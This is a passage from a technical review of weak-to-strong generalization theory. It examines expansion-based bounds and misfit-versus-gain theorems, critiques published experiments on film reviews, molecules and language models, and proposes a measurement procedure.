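$$\text{err}(f,y) = \text{err}(f,\tilde y) + \alpha(1-2u)$$

where $\text{err}(f,\tilde y)$ is the rate at which the student disagrees with the weak labels. The second term appears because a corrected label counts as a disagreement but not as a mistake, while a copied error counts as a mistake but not as a disagreement. To guarantee a gain, a theory has to show that $u$ is large enough.

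For a fully robust student, this takes only a few steps. The correctly labelled inputs that the student gets right form one of the sets that must expand, so they have neighbours among the wrongly labelled inputs. The student gives those neighbours the same answer, which is the right one because all these inputs belong to the same true class. If the student is right on at least three quarters of the correctly labelled inputs, it must therefore correct at least $\tfrac{3}{4}c$ of the wrong labels. Substituting this for $u$ gives the main terms of Theorem 4.1, which adds a penalty for the share $\rho$ of inputs where the student is not robust:

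$$\text{err}(f,y) \le \text{err}(f,\tilde y) + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho$$

The theorem requires expansion with $q < \tfrac{3}{4}(1-2\alpha)$. It also requires that the student disagree with the weak label, or not be robust, on at most a fraction $(1-\alpha+3c\alpha)/4$ of inputs. This second condition ensures that the student gets the three quarters right.

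For a worked example, let $\alpha = 0.2$ and $c = 0.8$. A fully robust student that is right on every correctly labelled input must correct at least 80% of the wrong labels, so it disagrees with at least $c\alpha = 0.16$ of all labels. Mistakes on correctly labelled inputs would only increase the disagreement. The table takes a disagreement of 0.16 and compares Theorem 4.1 with a tighter version from the paper's appendix. There, $c' = c/(1-\alpha+c\alpha)$ and the bound is

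$$\text{err}(f,y) \le \frac{\text{err}(f,\tilde y) - \alpha(2c'-1) + 2c'\alpha\rho}{1-2c'\alpha}$$

| Non-robust share $\rho$ | Theorem 4.1 | Tighter version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Under Theorem 4.1, the guaranteed gain disappears once the student is non-robust on 12% of inputs. At 20%, the theorem may not apply, because disagreement and non-robustness together can reach 0.36, which exceeds the limit of 0.32. The tighter version still guarantees a gain at 20% if $q$ is below 0.44. This version is exact for the fully robust student. With a disagreement of 0.16, that student must be right on all correctly labelled inputs and on 80% of the mislabelled ones, which leaves an error of 0.04. An experimenter who uses the simpler formula could wrongly conclude that the theory doesn't account for an observed gain.

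The lower limit on disagreement is also a useful check. If the measured disagreement were 0.15, Theorem 4.1 would give an even better bound of 0.11, but a fully robust student can't disagree with the weak labels that little when $c = 0.8$. Such a measurement would mean that the student is less robust than assumed or that the estimate of $c$ is too high. A student that reproduces every weak label has zero disagreement and no gain. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a student can't be robust if the data expand.

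The bounds also hold for students that are only η-robust, but then the data must satisfy a stronger condition called robust expansion. Ordinary expansion counts a wrongly labelled review as a neighbour even if the only link to it is a very unlikely paraphrase. Robust expansion disregards the weakest links by using the smallest part of $A$ that accounts for a share $1-\eta$ of the probability linking $U$ to its neighbours. An experimenter who measures ordinary expansion therefore needs a student whose answer stays the same under every paraphrase.

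### Estimating expansion from a sample

A sample of a few thousand reviews will contain hardly any pairs that are paraphrases of each other, so its neighbourhoods look empty even if the underlying distribution expands. Lang and colleagues solve this by generating neighbours. For each wrongly labelled review $x$, they produce a rewrite $n(x)$ that the supervisor labels correctly. For a given set $U$, the estimate is

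$$\hat c(U) = \frac{\text{share of wrongly labelled reviews with } n(x)\in U}{\text{share of correctly labelled reviews in } U}$$

and the estimate of $c$ is the smallest such value over all the sets that the student class can produce.

If we ignore robustness, the ratio is a student's accuracy on rewrites of the wrongly labelled reviews divided by its accuracy on the correctly labelled reviews, because $U$ contains reviews that the student gets right.

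Lang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the true value of $c(U)$ for any of the sets is unlikely to be much lower than its estimate. The margin of error scales roughly with $\sqrt{d/n_A}$, where $n_A$ is the number of wrongly labelled examples and $d$ is the VC dimension of the collection of sets, a measure of how flexible the collection is. Finding the set with the smallest ratio is computationally intractable, so they instead retrain the student on several random subsets of the data, calculate the ratio for each trained student and take the lowest.

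Using a single rewrite per review can make the estimate of $c$ too low, because it can miss other neighbours that lie in $U$. Searching only a few sets can make the estimate too high, because the search can miss the worst set. The reported number is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on $c$.

### The film review experiment

Lang and colleagues applied this to IMDb, a dataset with 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive. Their supervisor was the rule described earlier, based on the keywords "incredible" and "horrible". It gives no label when the two words occur equally often or not at all, and it labelled only 6% of reviews. The student was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings. They trained it five times, each time on a random 80% of the labelled reviews, and used the weak labels of the remaining 20% to decide when to stop.

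To make each rewrite, a paraphrase model first reworded the review without using either keyword, and GPT-4 then rewrote one sentence to include the keyword that matches the true sentiment. For example, a negative review that called watching the film "an incredible burden" was changed to say "a burden" and then "a horrible burden". A classifier trained on true labels, with an error of 10.6%, filtered out rewrites that seemed to have changed the sentiment.

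| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error, $\alpha$ | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured $c$ | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with weak labels | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's observed error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The disagreement and the observed error are each the worst of the five runs, and the bounds come from the tighter version. For negative reviews, the bound is below the supervisor's error, so it guarantees an improvement. For positive reviews, it is above the supervisor's error and guarantees nothing, which is consistent with the lack of improvement there. The theory correctly distinguished the two cases, but two is a very small sample.

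The same figures allow a more direct test of the proposed mechanism. By the two-class formula above, they imply that the student corrected about 86% of the wrong labels on negative reviews and 41% on positive ones. The expansion argument requires these rates to be at least $c$ times the student's accuracy on correctly labelled reviews, or about 82% and 38%. The estimates are rough because the worst disagreement and the worst error may come from different runs, but the correction rates are close to the required minimums.

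This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the measured $c$ is essentially the student's relative accuracy on rewrites. A match therefore mainly shows that the student is about as accurate on the originals as on their rewrites. That supports the consistency part of the theory, but it doesn't predict the gain in advance, since calculating $c$ this way requires a trained student and true labels, which are enough to measure the gain directly.

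Over the five runs, the student's mean accuracy on positive reviews was 69.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, compared with 67.1% for the supervisor. The table shows no correction because it reports the worst run, while the average shows a small gain that could be noise. On negative reviews, the student's mean accuracy was 95.5%, so its average error was 4.5%. This is inconsistent with a worst error of 4%, unless the two figures come from different data. Given the reported standard deviation of 1.4 points, at least one run must have had an error of about 5% or more, which leaves no clear margin below the bound.

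Lang and colleagues also left the non-robust share out of their calculations, so the bounds in the table apply to a fully robust student. With the other figures unchanged, the guarantee for negative reviews would hold as long as the student was non-robust on less than about 26% of them. The student may well meet this requirement if a review counts as non-robust only when paraphrases often change the student's answer. The requirement is much harder to meet if a review counts as non-robust when any single possible paraphrase changes the answer. The measured $c$ requires this stricter definition because it is ordinary expansion.

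### Coverage expansion in the same experiment

On reviews where the two keywords appeared equally often or not at all, the student could rely only on what it had learned from the covered 6%. Its mean accuracy on these was 85.8% for negative reviews and 74.9% for positive ones. The word-count student classified every uncovered review as negative. Over the whole test set, accuracy was 81.8% for the SentenceBERT student, 50.1% for the word-count student, and 89.4% for a SentenceBERT classifier trained on true labels.

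The theorem for this effect requires the uncovered reviews of a class to expand to both its correctly labelled and its wrongly labelled reviews. If the student is robustly wrong on many uncovered reviews, it must also be wrong on their correctly labelled neighbours, and so disagree with the weak labels there. Expansion to the wrongly labelled reviews tightens the bound, because some of the disagreement then comes from the student correcting the supervisor's errors.

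For positive reviews, the measured expansion was 0.75 towards correctly labelled reviews and 0.55 towards wrongly labelled ones. The bound on the student's error was 0.33, and the worst observed error was 0.29. For negative reviews, the expansion values were 0.16 and 0.98 respectively, the bound was 0.37, and the worst observed error was 0.16.

The result for negative reviews is fragile. The theorem applies only if the disagreement plus the non-robust share is less than $c_1(1-q-\alpha)$, where $c_1$ is the expansion towards correctly labelled reviews. Even with $q = 0$, this limit is $0.16 \times 0.89 = 0.14$, and the disagreement alone is 0.12. If the student were non-robust on more than about 2% of uncovered negative reviews, the theorem would give no bound. The student did well on these reviews, but expansion has not been shown to be the reason.

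### What can distort the measurement

The theory only considers neighbours with the same true label. If a rewrite changes the sentiment, a consistent student will be wrong on one of the two versions, and the measured $c$ no longer measures correction. Filtering the rewrites with a classifier helps but can introduce a bias. The classifier in this experiment appears to have been a linear model on the same SentenceBERT embeddings as the student. It would tend to reject rewrites that these embeddings represent badly and keep those the student classifies easily, which would inflate $c$. Human annotators, or at least a model with different representations, would be a safer check.

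The search over students is also weak because five classifiers trained in the same way on overlapping data will tend to make similar mistakes, so the lowest of their five ratios may be far above the true minimum. This is a serious problem for claims about students that have not been trained yet, but less so for explaining the results of these five, because the proof for each student uses only that student's set.

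The formal guarantee can't compensate for a weak search at this scale. Among 25,000 reviews, the rule mislabels only about 110 negative and 165 positive reviews, so sampling alone gives the share in the numerator a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A linear classifier on SentenceBERT's 768 features has a VC dimension of 769, and the guaranteed margin of error for $c$ is far greater than 1. A useful guarantee would need many more wrongly labelled examples or a much simpler class of students.

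Expansion, $c$, can take almost any value depending on the choice of neighbourhood. If each text's only neighbour is itself, correctly and wrongly labelled texts have no links and $c$ is zero, although every student is perfectly robust. If all texts of the same class are neighbours, $c$ is as high as possible, but only a student that gives the whole class one answer is fully robust. Widening the neighbourhood generally raises $c$ and lowers robustness, so a published value of $c$ means little without the robustness for the same neighbourhood. The rewrites here came from two successive changes, one of which followed a targeted instruction to insert a word. A neighbourhood wide enough to include them must also include many other texts, and robustness then requires the student to be consistent on those too.

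Expansion also has to be measured in the direction that the theorem uses. An older result on self-training, by Wei and colleagues, depends on how many correctly labelled neighbours there are for the wrongly labelled inputs on which the student is wrong. In the notation of Lang and colleagues, it requires a $c$ above $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. On the film reviews, expansion in this direction was 0.17 for the negative class, above the required 0.12, but 0.32 for the positive class, below the required 0.49. For the same positive reviews, expansion was 0.50 in the direction that Theorem 4.1 uses. A reported expansion value can't be compared with either theorem unless the paper states the direction.

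Finally, measuring expansion requires true labels to separate the classes, find the supervisor's errors and check the rewrites. Measuring robustness doesn't require them, because the experimenter only compares the student's answers on a text and its paraphrases. However, sampling can't reliably establish that $\eta = 0$. If 10% of a text's paraphrases change the answer, there is still a 12% chance that none of 20 sampled paraphrases will change it. The average rate of changed answers is much easier to estimate, but using it requires measuring robust expansion as well.

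### Larger models and generated labels

Lang and colleagues call their experiments limited in scope. A brief literature search found no later measurement of $c$ for labels generated by a language model or for a fine-tuned language model as the student.

The closest follow-up found is a thesis, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), which trains Llama 3 8B on labels that the same model produced with 16 solved examples in its prompt. The student isn't given those examples and learns only from the labels of 100 texts, through a small set of added weights. Its accuracy on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, was 86.0%, compared with 75.1% for the prompted model. The thesis attributes such gains to pseudolabel correction and coverage expansion. It estimates how consistent the student is on similar inputs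 and how many wrong labels the student corrects, but it doesn't estimate $c$. Because the supervisor and student are the same underlying model, the result also provides little evidence about supervision by a weaker model.

Measuring expansion with a real weak model as supervisor should be feasible. With no keywords to insert, the experimenter can instead generate many paraphrases of each wrongly labelled text, run the supervisor on them and keep those it labels correctly. Recording how many paraphrases this takes is useful because robust expansion depends on how likely the correctly labelled neighbours are. If the supervisor repeats its error on nearly every paraphrase of a text, expansion is low in that text's neighbourhood and the theory guarantees little correction there.

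This suggests a test with two supervisors that have the same accuracy on each class. One makes errors that depend on wording, so paraphrasing often removes them, while the other makes errors that depend on content, such as a false belief about the subject. If expansion explains the gain, the student should correct far more of the errors that depend on wording. The experimenter would have to confirm that the student is equally consistent across paraphrases with both supervisors, and that it can't predict one kind of error more easily for some other reason. Repeating this on a range of tasks, and comparing the share of corrected errors with $c$ times the accuracy on correctly labelled inputs on each, would be a much stronger test than one on two classes of film reviews.

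## Measuring misfit and comparing it with the gain

Misfit is much easier to measure than expansion. The experimenter runs the student and the weak supervisor on the same inputs and compares their predictions, which requires neither paraphrases nor true labels. If the size of the gain could be calculated from the misfit, experimenters could tell how much a student had improved on its supervisor without knowing the right answers. The theorem by Charikar and colleagues outlined earlier relates the gain to the misfit for squared error, and later papers extended it to classification, the setting of most language model experiments.

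### The projection argument

Let $w$ stand for the supervisor's predictions on all inputs, $s$ for the student's and $g$ for the true values, and let $\|a-b\|^2$ be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. The theorem states that

$$\|s-g\|^2 \le \|w-g\|^2 - \|s-w\|^2$$

so the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

The proof treats each set of predictions as a point in a space with one dimension per input. The functions the student can learn form a region of this space, and a student that minimizes squared error on unlimited weak labels ends up at $s$, the point in the region closest to $w$. Realizability means that $g$ is also in the region, and convexity means that the straight line from $s$ to $g$ stays inside it. No step along this line can lead closer to $w$, because $s is already the closest point, so the directions from $s$ to $g$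 and from $s$ to $w$ form an angle of at least 90°. The squared distance from $w$ to $g$ is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the theorem.

In nearly all their experiments, Charikar and colleagues keep the student's representation fixed and train only a linear layer on top. Small steps in the opposite direction then also stay in the region, so the angle is exactly 90° and the gain equals the misfit. The theorem is easier to test for linear students because it predicts their gain exactly.

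An example with two inputs shows what happens when realizability fails. Suppose the student can predict any value for the first input but only zero for the second, so its region is the horizontal axis. The supervisor predicts (0.6, 0.5), and the closest point on the axis is (0.6, 0). If we add the squared differences instead of averaging them, the misfit is $0.5^2 = 0.25$.

| True values | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain (reduction in error) | Misfit |
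|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0.3) | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the true values lie on the axis and the gain equals the misfit. In the second row, they lie off the axis and the student does slightly worse than its supervisor. The student's predictions and the misfit are the same in both rows, so telling the two cases apart requires information about the true values.

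For a linear student, the difference between gain and misfit has a simple form. Let $g_s$ be the best approximation to the truth that the student can express, which is (1, 0) in both rows. Then

$$\text{gain} = \|s-w\|^2 - 2\langle w-s,\; g-g_s\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. Here $w-s$ is the part of the supervisor's predictions that the student dropped, and $g-g_s$ is the part of the truth that it can't express. In the second row these are (0, 0.5) and (0, 0.3), which takes 0.3 off the gain. If the second true value were −0.3 instead, the same term would add 0.3 and the gain would be 0.55. Failed realizability therefore reduces the gain only when the supervisor is partly right about something the student can't represent. Probing the student's representation, the subject of the next section, can establish how large $g-g_s$ is, but not whether it correlates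 with what the student dropped.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that only come within a squared distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth and train on $n$ examples. It adds error terms that scale with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $n^{-1/4}$, which can easily exceed the misfit. In the second row, $\varepsilon$ is 0.09 and the supervisor's error is 0.20, but the explicit bound in their proof only limits the student's error to 0.64. Halving the $n^{-1/4}$ term would take 16 times as many examples.

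Limited data also affects the comparison in a more predictable way. Suppose the target is realizable and a small training sample makes a linear student deviate randomly from its ideal position, with deviations that average to zero. On average, this sampling noise raises the misfit and lowers the gain by the same amount, the mean squared deviation, so the misfit exceeds the gain by twice that amount. An experimenter can estimate this excess without true labels by training two students on separate samples of the same size, because the expected squared distance between them equals the excess. Subtracting the estimate from the misfit should give a better prediction of the gain.

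### From squared error to accuracy

The theorem doesn't carry over to accuracy. In a task with two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree. If $D$ is the rate of disagreement and $p$ is the share of disagreements in which the student is right, then

$$\text{gain in accuracy} = Dp - D(1-p) = D(2p-1)$$

Suppose the student and supervisor disagree on 200 of 1,000 test items, and the student is right on 140 of these and the supervisor on the other 60. The student's accuracy is then 8 points higher. The standard error of this gain is about 1.4 points, because the 800 items on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference. Treating the two accuracies, 70% and 78%, as independent would give a standard error of about 2.0 points. If the student is right on only 100 of the 200 disagreements, the gain is zero, although the misfit is the same.

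For hard labels coded as 0 and 1, the squared misfit is $D$. The gain in accuracy can't exceed this misfit, and equals it only if $p = 1$, meaning that the student is right in every disagreement. Under the theorem's conditions, misfit is instead a lower limit on the reduction in squared error. Those conditions don't hold here because the average of a "yes" and a "no" is not a class, so hard classifiers don't form a convex set.

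In the worst run of the film review experiment, for example, the formula for accuracy implies that the student was right in about 79% of its disagreements on negative reviews but only 47% on positive ones. The positive class therefore had no gain, although its misfit was more than twice that of the negative class.

Raising the misfit can also easily lower accuracy. If a student copies a supervisor that is 70% accurate and then reverses a random 10% of its answers, the student is right in only 30% of the resulting disagreements, and its accuracy falls 4 points below the supervisor's. With more than two classes, the two models can disagree and both be wrong, so the gain becomes $D(p-r)$, where $r$ is the share of disagreements in which the supervisor is right.

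### Tests on molecules and on text scores

Charikar and colleagues tested their theorem on three datasets of molecular properties: ESOL (solubility in water), FreeSolv (the energy released when a molecule dissolves) and Lipop (how readily it dissolves in fats). The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs. The supervisors were eight 2-layer transformers with hidden sizes from 8 to 96, pretrained for two epochs. The student and the supervisors learned each task through a linear layer alone. The researchers plotted gain against misfit and concluded that the misfit accurately characterizes the gain.

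Their tables allow a stricter check, because they list the supervisor's error minus the misfit next to the student's actual error. According to the theorem, the second number should not exceed the first. These are the averages for Lipop over three splits of the data:

| Supervisor's hidden size | Supervisor's error minus misfit | Student's error | Misfit minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.17 |
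| 64 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.08 |
| 48 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| 32 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 0.07 |
| 24 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 0.04 |

The misfit exceeds the gain in every row, and in all 16 rows for the other two datasets. In four of the eight ESOL rows and one FreeSolv row, the misfit is even larger than the supervisor's error. The gain cannot be that large, because the student's squared error would then be negative. Charikar and colleagues conclude from these cases that the error terms are not negligible. The theorem is still valid, but at least one of its conditions fails on real data by enough that the misfit overstates the gain.

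The misfit might still help to rank students. The researchers propose training one student per supervisor and choosing the student with the smallest value of supervisor error minus misfit. This criterion picks the best student on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv it picks the student of the supervisor with hidden size 32. That student has an error of 5.00, while the best student has an error of 3.84. Over all eight students, the rank correlation between the criterion and the student's error is 0.93 on Lipop, 0.64 on ESOL and 0.57 on FreeSolv.

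However, ranking the students by their supervisor's hidden size, largest first, gives correlations of 0.76, 0.93 and 0.93. Hidden size was therefore the better guide on two of the three datasets, and the experimenter knows it before training anything. The proposed rule also requires the supervisor's true error, and an experimenter who has the labels to measure that error could use them to score the students directly.

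The tests on text also used numerical targets. In one, BERT with 110 million parameters learned to score essays by English learners on six criteria, such as grammar and cohesion, with smaller BERT models as supervisors. In the other, camembert-large, a French model with 335 million parameters, learned to score reviews of public services, with eight other French models as supervisors. Charikar and colleagues report that the plots largely follow the trend in their other results. They give no tables for these tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the misfit also exceeds the gain here.

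### Classification with KL divergence

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the argument to classifiers that output probabilities. The inequality behind the projection proof also holds for Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes squared distance and KL divergence. If CE is the cross-entropy loss, their result is

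$$\text{CE}(g,s) \le \text{CE}(g,w) - \text{KL}(s\,\|\,w)$$

where $\text{KL}(s\|w)$ is the average over inputs of $\sum_i s_i \log(s_i/w_i)$, summed over the classes. The conditions are again realizability and convexity, and the student has to minimize this same divergence during training. It is the reverse of the usual one, since ordinary cross-entropy training on soft weak labels minimizes $\text{KL}(w\|s)$.

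The direction in which misfit is measured affects the comparison. Suppose the supervisor and student always choose the same answer, which is right 90% of the time, but the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.6 and the student 0.9. The supervisor's loss is 0.551 and the student's is 0.325, a reduction of 0.226. $\text{KL}(s\|w)$ is also 0.226, as the theory predicts for a student that matches the true probabilities. $\text{KL}(w\|s)$ is 0.311, so an experimenter who measured misfit in this direction, the usual one, would find it larger than the gain even though the prediction holds. Accuracy doesn't change because the models always choose the same answer, so the reduction in loss comes entirely from the student's better confidence.

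Ordinary classifiers violate the convexity condition, because the average of two logistic functions is generally not a logistic function. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore give the student $k$ logistic output layers, called heads, and train it to output a weighted average of their probabilities. This adds error that shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{c/k}$, where $c$ is the number of classes, but the constants in their proof can make it large. With two classes and 100 heads, the added error is about 2.3 if on every input some available head could give either class a probability as low as 10%. Random guessing has a loss of 0.69, so the proof guarantees nothing at this scale. The experiments test whether the relation between misfit and gain holds more tightly than the proof requires, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that it seems to.

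For text, they used four datasets: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), SciQ (science questions), CosmosQA (reading comprehension that needs common sense) and Amazon Polarity (positive and negative product reviews). The smallest GPT-2 model learned from true labels on half the training data, then labelled the other half. The students were gpt2-medium, gpt2-large and gpt2-xl. All representations stayed fixed, and each student had 100 heads with a penalty on large weights. They averaged the results over ten random initializations of the heads.

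Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor. On all four datasets, misfit increased from gpt2-medium to gpt2-xl while test loss decreased, so misfit and gain rose together. Accuracy never fell with size on any dataset except BoolQ. In image classifiers, misfit also rose as loss fell.

Each text dataset has only three students, which differ in size, so the correlation alone is weak evidence. The theory also requires the gain to be at least as large as the misfit, apart from the error term, but the misfit was consistently larger.

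Mulgund and Pabbaraju examined two possible causes. First, they varied the number of heads from 1 to 100. As they added heads, the excess of misfit over gain shrank by smaller and smaller amounts on every dataset except ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. This was a useful test of what happens when the convexity assumption is broken, since a student with one head is an ordinary classifier.

They considered failed realizability a more important cause, because even students trained on true labels kept a substantial test loss. Some of that loss could come from ambiguous questions, which weakens the evidence. If reasonable people would split 70 to 30 on an answer, a student that predicts 70% satisfies the realizability assumption but still has a loss of 0.61.

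To remove this cause, they scored the supervisor and the student against the predictions of the best strong model, trained on true labels, instead of against the truth. The student can express the best strong model by construction, so realizability holds. The gain and misfit then matched much more closely.

In the second row of the two-input example, the best strong model predicts (1, 0). Scored against that prediction instead of (1, 0.3), the student has a gain of 0.25, equal to its misfit, although it is actually worse than its supervisor. For linear students under squared error, gain and misfit would match exactly on any dataset, because replacing $g$ with $g_s$ removes the term that separates them. The close match therefore suggests that the heads came near the minimum that the theorem requires, and that failed realizability caused much of the original excess. It doesn't establish that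 misfit measures improvement on the task.

The repair is still useful as a diagnostic, because computing the gain with and without it measures how much the failure of realizability affects the gain. This comparison requires a strong ceiling model, which needs true labels.

### Agreement under ordinary fine-tuning

Most weak-to-strong experiments fine-tune the whole student with ordinary cross-entropy, and none of the results so far cover this case. Burns and colleagues reported the agreement rate, which is $1-D$. It was lower for larger students, which generally gained more. According to Charikar and colleagues, the loss that rewards confident predictions also lowered agreement while improving performance. They see this as a sign that misfit partly determines the gain in classification too, though they expect any theorem to need additional terms.

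Agreement limits the gain. If a supervisor is 70% accurate and its student agrees with it on 80% of examples, the student can reach at most 90% accuracy, by being right in every disagreement. But an average agreement rate doesn't show how often the student is right when the two disagree. The confidence loss could have helped by increasing $D$, $p$ or both, and an experimenter needs the accuracies as well as the agreement to separate these effects.

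Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a comparable limit for the loss. With $d$ for the KL divergence and $C$ for a positive constant,

$$|d(g,s) - d(g,w)| \le C\sqrt{d(w,s)}$$

Like $D$, the misfit in this bound limits how much better or worse the student can perform than its supervisor, but it doesn't determine which of the two performs better.

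Yao and colleagues tested their theory on CAI-Harmless, a dataset in which the model picks the less harmful of two replies. They used GPT-2 models and four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and split the data into three sets of 4,000 examples. A given student was more accurate when its supervisor was more accurate. They then trained students for more epochs so that they fit the weak labels more closely. The students' accuracy fell towards that of their supervisors, which was 92.45% for the smallest Pythia model and 90.95% for the smallest GPT-2. GPT-2-XL eventually became less accurate than its supervisor.

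Most of these results are consistent with a link between misfit and gain, since both should shrink as the student imitates the supervisor more closely. GPT-2-XL is an exception. Its accuracy was lower than the supervisor's, so the two models must still have disagreed on some test examples, and the student must have been wrong on most of them. The gain was therefore negative even though the misfit was positive. However, the test is indirect because it uses the number of epochs in place of the misfit. In the main text, Yao and colleagues plot misfit against gain only for synthetic data, where the two roughly match.

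The epoch experiment also points to a problem with applying the projection argument to full fine-tuning. In the theorem, misfit remains after training because the student can't express the supervisor's errors. With enough training, a fully fine-tuned language model can often fit nearly all its training labels, so much of its misfit may remain only because training stopped early. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of misfit because it assumes the student has reached the minimum. How this misfit relates to the gain depends on whether the student learns the truth before it learns the errors.

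Yao and colleagues also show that misfit limits how far the student's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, can differ from the supervisor's. The difference is at most $2\sqrt{1-e^{-d(w,s)}}$, on a scale from 0 to 2, so a misfit of 0.05 allows a difference of 0.44. For two classes this is 0.22 on the more common scale, where the two supervisors had errors of only 0.049 and 0.042. The bound is too loose to predict much, but calibration is worth measuring alongside misfit because a change in confidence can account for the whole misfit, as in the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9.

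### Averaging over possible supervisors

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, dropped both convexity and realizability. They compare the expected gain with the expected misfit, where the expectation covers the randomness in training both models as well as the choice of test input. Under squared error, their result is

$$\text{expected gain} \ge \text{expected misfit} - 2\sqrt{E}\sqrt{V}$$

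where $E$ is the student's expected squared error and $V$ is its expected squared distance from what they call the posterior mean teacher. To picture this teacher, imagine repeating the experiment many times with different training samples and collecting all the runs that ended with the same student. The posterior mean teacher is the average of the supervisors' predictions in those runs.

If the student's predictions match this average, $V$ is zero and the expected gain equals the expected misfit. The student has then removed the random variation between supervisors. If $V$ is 0.01 and the student's error is 0.16, the inequality subtracts 0.08 from the misfit.

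The old assumptions still matter because any damage from violating them is now included in the subtracted term. With only one possible supervisor, the posterior mean teacher is that supervisor, and $V$ equals the misfit. The inequality then guarantees a gain only if the square root of the student's error is less than half the square root of the misfit. The first row of the two-input example does not meet this condition (0.4 against 0.25), although the student there improved. The inequality is therefore mainly informative about differences between possible supervisors, which a single training run can't measure.

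Xu and colleagues prove that $V$ vanishes in one case. The student is a linear model on a very wide layer of random features, the supervisors' weights vary with variance $B$, and the number of weakly labelled examples is a fraction $\gamma < 1$ of the supervisor's input dimension. As the student grows, the misfit approaches $B(1-\gamma)$ and the subtracted term goes to zero, so the gain also approaches $B(1-\gamma)$. If $B$ is 0.2, this limit is 0.10 for $\gamma = 0.5$ but only 0.02 for $\gamma = 0.9$. With more weak labels, the student copies its particular supervisor more exactly and so removes less random variation.

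For their language model tests, they fully fine-tuned GPT-2 models and Qwen models of 1.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. To approximate the posterior mean teacher, they trained several supervisors on separate parts of the data and averaged their predictions. On Amazon Polarity, students trained on the averaged labels had a lower test loss than students with a single supervisor, mainly because their predictions varied less between runs. Larger students with one supervisor came closer to those trained on the averaged labels.

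This supports the idea that averaging out random differences between supervisors helps. But averaging can't explain most of the effect of student size. In the same experiment, the largest part of the students' loss was bias, the error that remains after averaging over runs, and larger students improved mainly by reducing it. A student that exactly matches its posterior mean teacher has the same average prediction as the supervisors, and therefore the same bias, so bias wouldn't vary with size if every student did this. The reduction must come from something else, possibly knowledge from pretraining, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge the theory doesn't analyse.

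They also compared training with ordinary and reverse cross-entropy. Reverse cross-entropy produced the more accurate student in seven of 12 pairings of models and datasets. These included all six pairings on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences where students reached only 66–71% accuracy, but just one of six on CAI-Harmless, where they exceeded 92%. This is consistent with their claim that the reverse loss helps when supervisors are uncertain. But a loss for which a theorem relates misfit to gain doesn't always produce the most accurate student.

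### A measurement procedure

The measure of misfit has to match the measure used to report the gain. The table's predictions for the first two measures assume realizability, convexity and a student that has minimized the corresponding loss.

| Measure of the gain | Misfit to compare with it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Average squared distance | Gain at least equal to the misfit |
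| Cross-entropy on true labels | $\text{KL}(s\Vert w)$ | Gain at least equal to the misfit |
| Accuracy with two classes | Disagreement rate $D$ | Gain between $-D$ and $D$ |

Xu and colleagues also prove an inequality for $\text{KL}(w\|s)$, the misfit that ordinary training minimizes. But it concerns the reduction in $\text{KL}(\cdot\|g)$, a divergence that is infinite if the true labels are hard and the model gives any probability to a wrong class. With ordinary test data, $\text{KL}(s\|w)$ is therefore the misfit to compare with the gain in loss, even for a student trained in the usual direction. For such a student, the comparison tests an extension of the theorem.

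1. Compute both misfit and gain on the held-out test set. Misfit on the training examples can be close to zero for a student that has memorized the weak labels, even if it often disagrees with its supervisor elsewhere.

2. Retrain the supervisor on several subsets of its data, and train students with several seeds for each supervisor. If only a linear layer is trained, changing the seed may have almost no effect, so the student's examples should change as well. Report the results of each run, since an average can hide runs in which the student did worse than its supervisor.

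3. Plot gain against misfit together with the line on which they are equal. A high correlation is compatible with a misfit several times larger than the gain. Include comparisons in which the student's size stays fixed and only the supervisor or the data changes.

4. Score the models against the strong ceiling as well as against the truth. If gain and misfit match only against the ceiling, the misfit should not serve as an estimate of real improvement.

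5. Draw a random sample of the examples on which student and supervisor disagree, label it correctly and estimate $p$. With a disagreement rate of 20%, suppose the student is right on 35 of 50 labelled disagreements. The estimated gain is then 8 points, with a standard error of about 2.6. Labelling 50 examples from the whole test set would give a standard error of about 6 points, because only around ten of them would be disagreements. If the confidence interval for $p$ includes 0.5, the data do not settle whether the student has improved. The sample should be large enough to estimate $p$ separately for each class, because it can differ as much as it did for the film reviews.

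## Testing whether the student already represents the concept linearly

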